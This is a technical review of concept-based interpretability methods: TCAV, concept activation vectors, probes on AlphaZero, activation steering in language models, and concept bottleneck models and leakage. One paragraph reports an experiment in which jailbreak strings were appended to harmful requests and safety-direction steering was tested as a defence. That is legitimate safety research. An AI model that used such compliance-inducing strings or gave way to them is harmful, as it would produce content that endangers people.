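Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Stripes were important for predicting zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although the networks had not been trained to predict gender. For dumbbells, TCAV identified "arms" as the most important concept tested, using just 30 images per concept from a search engine. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the significance test rejected it.

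These results are plausible, but plausible results can mislead. Saliency maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised a network's weights. A test with captioned images is more convincing because the TCAV researchers knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written on it. In one network's training data, the word always named the right class. For the other three, a random word replaced the correct one at a different rate for each network. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, which stays high only if the network can rely on the picture.

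For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept. Accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth, since a network that can classify images without captions may still use them when present.

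Kim and colleagues then showed 50 people recruited online saliency maps for two of these networks. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is good evidence against relying on the maps, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV better, because none of the participants saw TCAV scores.

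The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the concepts that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, the scores were high for microaneurysms, a sign of that level, but also for a sign more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to make the model give that sign less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues did not make that change, so her explanation of the error is one expert's plausible but untested view.

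### A readable concept need not be a used one

The classifier in step 3 is a linear probe. If it separates the two sets accurately, the layer contains information about the concept, but the rest of the network may not use that information. There is reason to suspect that this is common, because *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first recognising the toilet.

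TCAV goes further than a probe because the directional derivative depends on how the later layers use the activations. If a direction has no effect on the later layers' output, the derivative along it is zero, but this rarely happens in practice. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using bars whose colour was unrelated to their orientation. The network classified every test image correctly, but colour could still be read from its activations. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, yet colour was significant under TCAV in two of the three layers.

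The CAV may also point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that a classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups, which can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two activations, and an unrelated feature adds the same random amount to both. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels the random amount, so the CAV points along (1, −1). The concept's own direction is (1, 0). If the logit is minus the second activation, adding the concept doesn't change it, but the derivative along the CAV is about 0.71 for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum.

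To fix this, they subtract the average activations of the examples without the concept from the average activations of the examples with it. In the case above this gives (1, 0), since the random amounts average out. They tested the method on computer-generated birds, where a single body part determined the species and the network had to use that part. The difference of averages gave perfect scores in all three networks they tried, while CAVs from classifiers did so in only one. They still recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present, because it is trained to do that.

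Averages don't help when a concept tends to occur with something else in the data. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, showed this with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. They trained a network on data in which triangles were the only red shapes, then tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. "Red" got a high TCAV score, even though the network probably was not using red, since it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. The CAV for "red" had become similar to the one for "triangle". CAVs for colours also tended to point away from each other, so the direction for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

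The directional derivative is therefore only partial evidence that the network uses the concept. It shows that a small movement in a particular direction would change the logit. Whether that direction corresponds to the concept depends on the examples, and the score doesn't measure whether the change is large enough to matter.

### Choosing the examples and the layer

Ramaswamy and colleagues built two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k and one from Pascal, which are both collections of labelled photographs. They used the same scene classifier for both and compared each pair of CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1, even though the CAVs identified their concepts well within their own collections. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions also have a similarity near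 0, so "the CAV for rock" has little meaning here unless the user names the collection. One likely cause is that the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data.

The choice of images without the concept also affects how well a CAV identifies it. When Nicolson and colleagues studied a network that detects melanoma, classifiers trained to distinguish images showing a clinical sign from random skin images reached only 50–65% accuracy, where 50% is chance. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60–75%. Classifiers for incidental features, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%. If a CAV barely identifies its concept, a high TCAV score is not convincing evidence that the network uses that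 concept.

The same concept can also get contradictory scores in different layers. In the artificial images, "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although probes identified shapes accurately in both. Nicolson and colleagues proved that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the function between the layers has a special form, which is unlikely in a real network. Complete disagreement occurred in only 2.1% of the combinations of concept and class they tested on ImageNet, but it is a good reason to test several layers.

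A CAV can also implicitly encode a concept's position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used this to study a class defined as "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random ones, correctly showing that the network treated the two sides differently.

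Even with the concept examples and layer fixed, the random images change between runs, so a user might get a score of 0.7 once and 0.5 the next time. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The TCAV score doesn't always settle in the same way, because an image whose derivative is close to zero can switch between counting and not counting, however precise the CAV becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. If the goal is a stable CAV, using as many random images as possible in one run and taking the difference of averages works better. These steps make a result repeatable, but they don't correct a misleading one, such as the score for "red".

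### Measuring the size of the effect

Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with Integrated Gradients to recover the magnitude that the TCAV score leaves out. They integrate the derivative in the CAV's direction over the path from a baseline to the image's activations, then multiply the result by the distance between the two along the CAV. One of their baselines is the image's activations with some of the concept direction subtracted. With that baseline, the final value is the output for the original activations minus the output for the altered ones. They average these values over the class, whereas TCAV counts how many derivatives are positive.

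Colour now scored close to zero for the network that judged the orientation of bars. On ImageNet's "basketball" class, ordinary TCAV gave scores of 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race, while the combined method's scores for both were indistinguishable from chance. Nobody knows whether the ImageNet network actually uses these concepts, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that their result does not prove it unbiased. The combined method also still has the problems of choosing a baseline and finding a good CAV.

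They then tested whether explanations of this kind help people by asking 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". Participants with no explanation were right 69% of the time, and those who saw concept scores for the whole class were right 65%. Adding scores for each image raised accuracy to 82%. However, the improvement was small and not statistically significant on images the network got wrong, where an explanation would be most useful. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a smaller benefit in a study of 125 people. Participants predicted a model's output with 65% accuracy when explanations used eight concepts, and 60% when they showed example images.

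### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so it is not very surprising that their activations contain human concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used the CAV approach to test whether AlphaZero had still learned human concepts. Their co-authors include Kim and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik.

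They took concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept they trained linear probes at every layer and at many points during training. They ran the same probes on the raw board position and on random targets, to check that the probes were detecting something the network had computed. Many concepts were easier to read from the network's layers than from the board, and many appeared at about the same time, early in training. Piece value was the first concept to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position well, and king safety and mobility became important later. A second training run gave very similar results.

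This study used probes without TCAV's directional derivatives, and McGrath and colleagues state that it measures correlation, not causation. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) reports similar probes for a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex. It also reports tests of whether the program's moves reflect the concepts. These tests give better evidence than the probes do that the program uses the concepts.

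Kim and colleagues suggested in 2018 that concepts from a superhuman network might help people improve. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to do this with AlphaZero. The researchers searched its activations for directions that represent chess concepts, and kept those that were novel compared with human games and that they could teach to another AI agent. They turned these concepts into puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters to study.

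### Concept directions in language models

Researchers now use concept directions to monitor and steer language models. They monitor a model by measuring how far its activations point along a direction, and steer it by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while it generates text. Wenkmann and Garreau list steering among the uses of CAVs. The idea also has other roots, including earlier work on meaningful directions in word representations and image generators, which Kim and colleagues cited.

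Concept vectors for language models are often built the same way as those for images. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) includes a method that steers with a vector obtained as in TCAV, by training a logistic classifier on a model's activations and taking its weight vector. A common alternative, described in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), is to average the differences in activations between paired inputs that do and do not express a behaviour. For individual words, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler method, subtracting the average activations for 100 other words from those for a request such as "Tell me about trumpets".

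The weaknesses also carry over. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) calls existing methods for finding these directions "incredibly brittle" because they depend on subtle choices in the algorithm. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear exactly why steering works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a model that learns its concept directions during training, so they don't have to be estimated afterward.

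Steering offers a more direct test than a derivative, because the researcher changes the activations and observes what the model writes. In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), researchers gave models 520 harmful requests, each followed by a string designed to make the model comply. They steered the models along five directions representing safety concepts, and along random directions for comparison. At the highest steering strength, Qwen3-8B's replies had an average harmfulness score of 0.079 with the safety directions and 0.377 with random ones. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were 0.201 and 0.332. The steering did not make Llama or Gemma models refuse any of 100 harmless requests on safety grounds.

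The gap between the safety directions and the random ones is good evidence that the safety directions affect what these models write. It is weaker evidence about what the models do without steering, because a large push along a direction can change the output even if the model barely uses that direction otherwise.

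## Concept Bottleneck Models: predicting through named concepts

TCAV looks for a human concept in a network that wasn't trained to represent it, and the direction it finds may be wrong or may have little effect on the prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this search by training the network to predict the concepts. The first part of the model, g, takes an input x, such as a knee X-ray, and predicts a value for each concept on a fixed list, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The second part, f, predicts the label, such as the severity of arthritis, from those values alone. The whole prediction is therefore f(g(x)).

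Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals already predicted named attributes first, but networks trained directly from image to label soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived this approach with a simple method that works for almost any network. They resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a loss that penalises wrong concept values. Training requires concept labels as well as the usual labels, but the finished model needs only the image.

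### Independent, sequential and joint training

Let c be the true concept values and y the true label. L_C measures the error in the concepts, L_Y measures the error in the label, and training adds up each loss over all the examples. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from true concept values, although it will receive predicted ones in use.
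- Sequential training fits g to the true concepts first, then fits f to g's predictions by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

In joint training, the number λ sets how much errors in predicting the concepts count. A λ near 0 gives an ordinary network, and a very large λ gives a model close to the sequential one. Joint training can adjust the concept values that g produces to help f predict the label. This can improve accuracy, but it can also make a value a less faithful measure of the concept it is named after.

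### Correcting a concept

A concept intervention replaces a predicted concept value and recomputes the final prediction. Suppose that f is the formula

grade = 0.5 + 1.2 × spur + 0.8 × narrowing

and that g predicts 0.9 for spur and 0.2 for narrowing. The grade is 0.5 + 1.08 + 0.16 = 1.74. A radiologist notices that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.66.

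The intervention changes the concept values the model predicted for the patient. It does not show that bone spurs cause arthritis, or that removing one would help. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling could still make the predicted grade more accurate, because swelling would be a good sign of the disease.

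### The original results

Koh and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, labelled with ten clinical concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The second has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the X-ray columns give the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes more weight. The bird columns give the share of wrong answers. The standard network doesn't predict concepts, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

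| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts | Bird species, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.482 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.496 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.482 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.627 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. The bottleneck lowered accuracy on birds by between two and seven percentage points.

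Linear probes on a standard network recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models predicted them. On the X-ray data, the concept error was 0.68 for the probes and about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. This is a reason for caution about TCAV, which relies on the same kind of probe. The gap is not very surprising, because training used the concept labels for most of the bottleneck network but only for the probe on the standard network.

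For the last column, the researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. Each species always appeared on one kind of background in training, and the researchers shuffled these pairings for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the species wrong, while the joint model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so that attribute appears on many backgrounds in training, and the background does not predict it well. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to protect against changes in background this way.

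"Concept Bottleneck Models" then simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f had learned from true concept values.

Corrections did not always help. An X-ray model trained jointly with a weak concept loss (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when it received the true concept values. Its own values did not match the real concepts well, so f had learned to use them differently. The joint bird model did not benefit from corrections either. Its f takes logits, which have no natural value for "yes", so the researchers had to choose a high logit for "yes" and a low one for "no". Giving f probabilities made corrections work better but raised the species error from 0.199 to 0.224. On X-rays,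 corrections also helped less when f was linear than when it had three layers, though the two were about equally accurate before corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain why. High accuracy on both labels and concepts therefore doesn't guarantee that corrections will work.

Another weakness of the bird concepts was that Koh and colleagues labelled them by species, because the original annotations were noisy. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, even in photographs that did not show the wings. They limited corrections to attributes visible in the picture, but still called the bird results optimistic.

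### Leakage

Concept values of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes, there is a bone spur", but f uses the exact values. Suppose two patients both have spurs, the first with mild arthritis and the second with severe arthritis, and joint training has led g to give 0.51 for the first and 0.99 for the second. In the formula above, the spur then adds 0.61 to the first patient's predicted grade and 1.19 to the second's, although the true concept value is the same. This is called leakage, which means that the concept values carry information about the label beyond what the named concepts mean. If a radiologist correctly sets both values to 1, the first patient's predicted grade rises by 0.59 and becomes less accurate.

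Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed how much extra information can leak through a concept by training X-ray models with only one concept each. Models given the true value of the concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the concept from the X-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The predicted value of a single concept therefore contained most of what the network had learned about the grade. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of the models given the true value.

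Margeloiu and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients and two other methods to draw saliency maps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The researchers concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Saliency maps are weak evidence for such a strong claim, and the researchers suspected that existing methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

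Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even in sequential training, where g is trained without the labels. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data containing no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were always false, so accuracy without leakage should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4, and that resemblance provides information about which digit it is.

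Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In another test, the label was whether at least two of three random numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Those two concepts agree half the time, which determines the label. Otherwise, the label depends on the third number. A model using only the true values of the two concepts can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models with a weak enough concept loss exceeded 90%.

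### Attempts to stop it

One remedy is to pass only yes or no to f, which removes the difference between 0.51 and 0.99 but usually lowers accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, identified two reasons for this and proposed a fix for each. First, the list of concepts may be incomplete, so they added a side channel, a set of extra yes/no values that the model learns for itself. The user can leave these out when a prediction must use only the named concepts. Second, ordinary concept bottleneck models predict each concept separately, so they can predict both fur and scales for the same animal. The new model predicts concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones.

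On birds, the model that predicts concepts in sequence identified the species correctly 81.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the best leaky model. It got all 112 concepts right for 81.4% of images, compared with 47.9% for the leaky model. Corrections improved its predictions but made those of the jointly trained models worse. It also took longer to train, with each pass through the hospital records taking 173 seconds instead of 24.

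The two figures, 81.7% and 81.4%, are suspiciously close. Every bird of a species has the same concept labels, so a model that identifies the species can predict all 112 concepts without detecting each one. Predicting the concepts in sequence makes this easier, because the first few predictions narrow down the species. The result therefore does not show that the model detects the individual attributes, though the improvement from corrections is real.

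*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and other recent work try to measure leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept gives about the label than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more information one predicted concept gives about another than their true values give about each other. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and a model called ProbCBM scored 0.108, in a single training run of each. A third model, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that a prediction depends on the concepts.

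### What the bird models look at

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) re-examined the bird photographs, which had become the standard test for these models. The species-wide labels agreed with the original annotations of individual images only 82% of the time. Classifiers given only the image-level annotations identified at most 37.5% of species, while published bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations come from one crowd worker per image and contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But the gap is far too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

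One experiment tested where the extra accuracy came from by computing each concept value from a single small patch of the image. A linear classifier then identified the species from the concept values. Its accuracy fell from 72% with a normal network to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide. Most of the extra information had come from outside the patch, such as from other parts of the bird. Training the patch model jointly with the species labels raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

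Even the patch model often relied on the wrong part of the bird. When it was trained on species-wide labels, its strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because it was inferring the body's colour from the very distinctive head. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. These results are much better evidence than the saliency maps of 2021, because the researchers knew exactly which pixels had produced each value.

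They also blurred the relevant body part in images given to a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept's value fell by only 0.034 on average, about 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, and the concept values would have given a reader little idea why.

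### Missing concepts and the cost of labels

Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can be sure they have listed every concept that matters. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, address the second problem by representing each concept with a vector, which can carry more information than a single number. An intervention swaps one vector for another. These models still need concept labels, and their vectors can pass along information that the concept values don't contain. Saralajew and colleagues tested one with image-level labels. It identified species with 67.5% accuracy, but a linear classifier using only its concept values reached 52.2%.

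*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because a model that uses only an incomplete list of concepts cannot be accurate. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of species. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and improved when it received corrections.

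That last result depended on an extra loss that penalises wrong labels after the true concept values have replaced the predicted ones. Corrections barely helped some leaky models trained without this loss. The leaky model trained with it also weighted the concepts much like the independent model did. For each species, the two models shared about 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different random starts.

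This convincingly answers the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but it is less convincing on interpretability. The five largest weights may be on named concepts, but the unnamed values still account for the 26-point gain in accuracy, and nobody can interpret them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model restricted to an incomplete list explains no more and is much less accurate. That is reasonable as long as users know the explanation is partial.

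*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes two other variants that reduce the labelling work. A post hoc bottleneck starts from a trained network and expresses its activations in terms of a bank of concept vectors, which makes the method practical for large models. Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model suggest the concepts. A model such as CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, then supplies the concept values, so people do not have to label anything.

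These methods can easily produce hundreds of plausible concepts, but high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones, each defined by an arbitrary dividing line through the space of possible images. With 100 such concepts, a model classified digits as odd or even with 92% accuracy, and with 78% accuracy when the concept values were limited to yes or no. Their test used small networks and four kinds of digit, so it doesn't show that concepts from language models are arbitrary. Saralajew and colleagues cite a more direct test of bottlenecks built without human concept labels, in which the concept values kept 87–90% of their size after researchers deleted the part of the image that the concept described.

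### Language models and human experts

Similar ideas have been applied to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, for example, describes one that learns its concepts during training. Espinosa Zarlenga compares interventions with steering, since in both the researcher wants to change one concept and leave the rest of the model's information intact. Steering researchers assume that activations contain much more than the concept of interest, and try to confine the concept to a part they can change separately. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers working on concept bottlenecks should do the same.

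The accuracy gains are limited evidence that interventions help people, because Koh and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga all took their corrections from the datasets' own labels rather than from a radiologist or birdwatcher using the model. A real expert has to notice which predicted concepts are wrong, has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. The X-ray result is somewhat more realistic than the bird result, because most of its concept labels came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would require careful studies with people.
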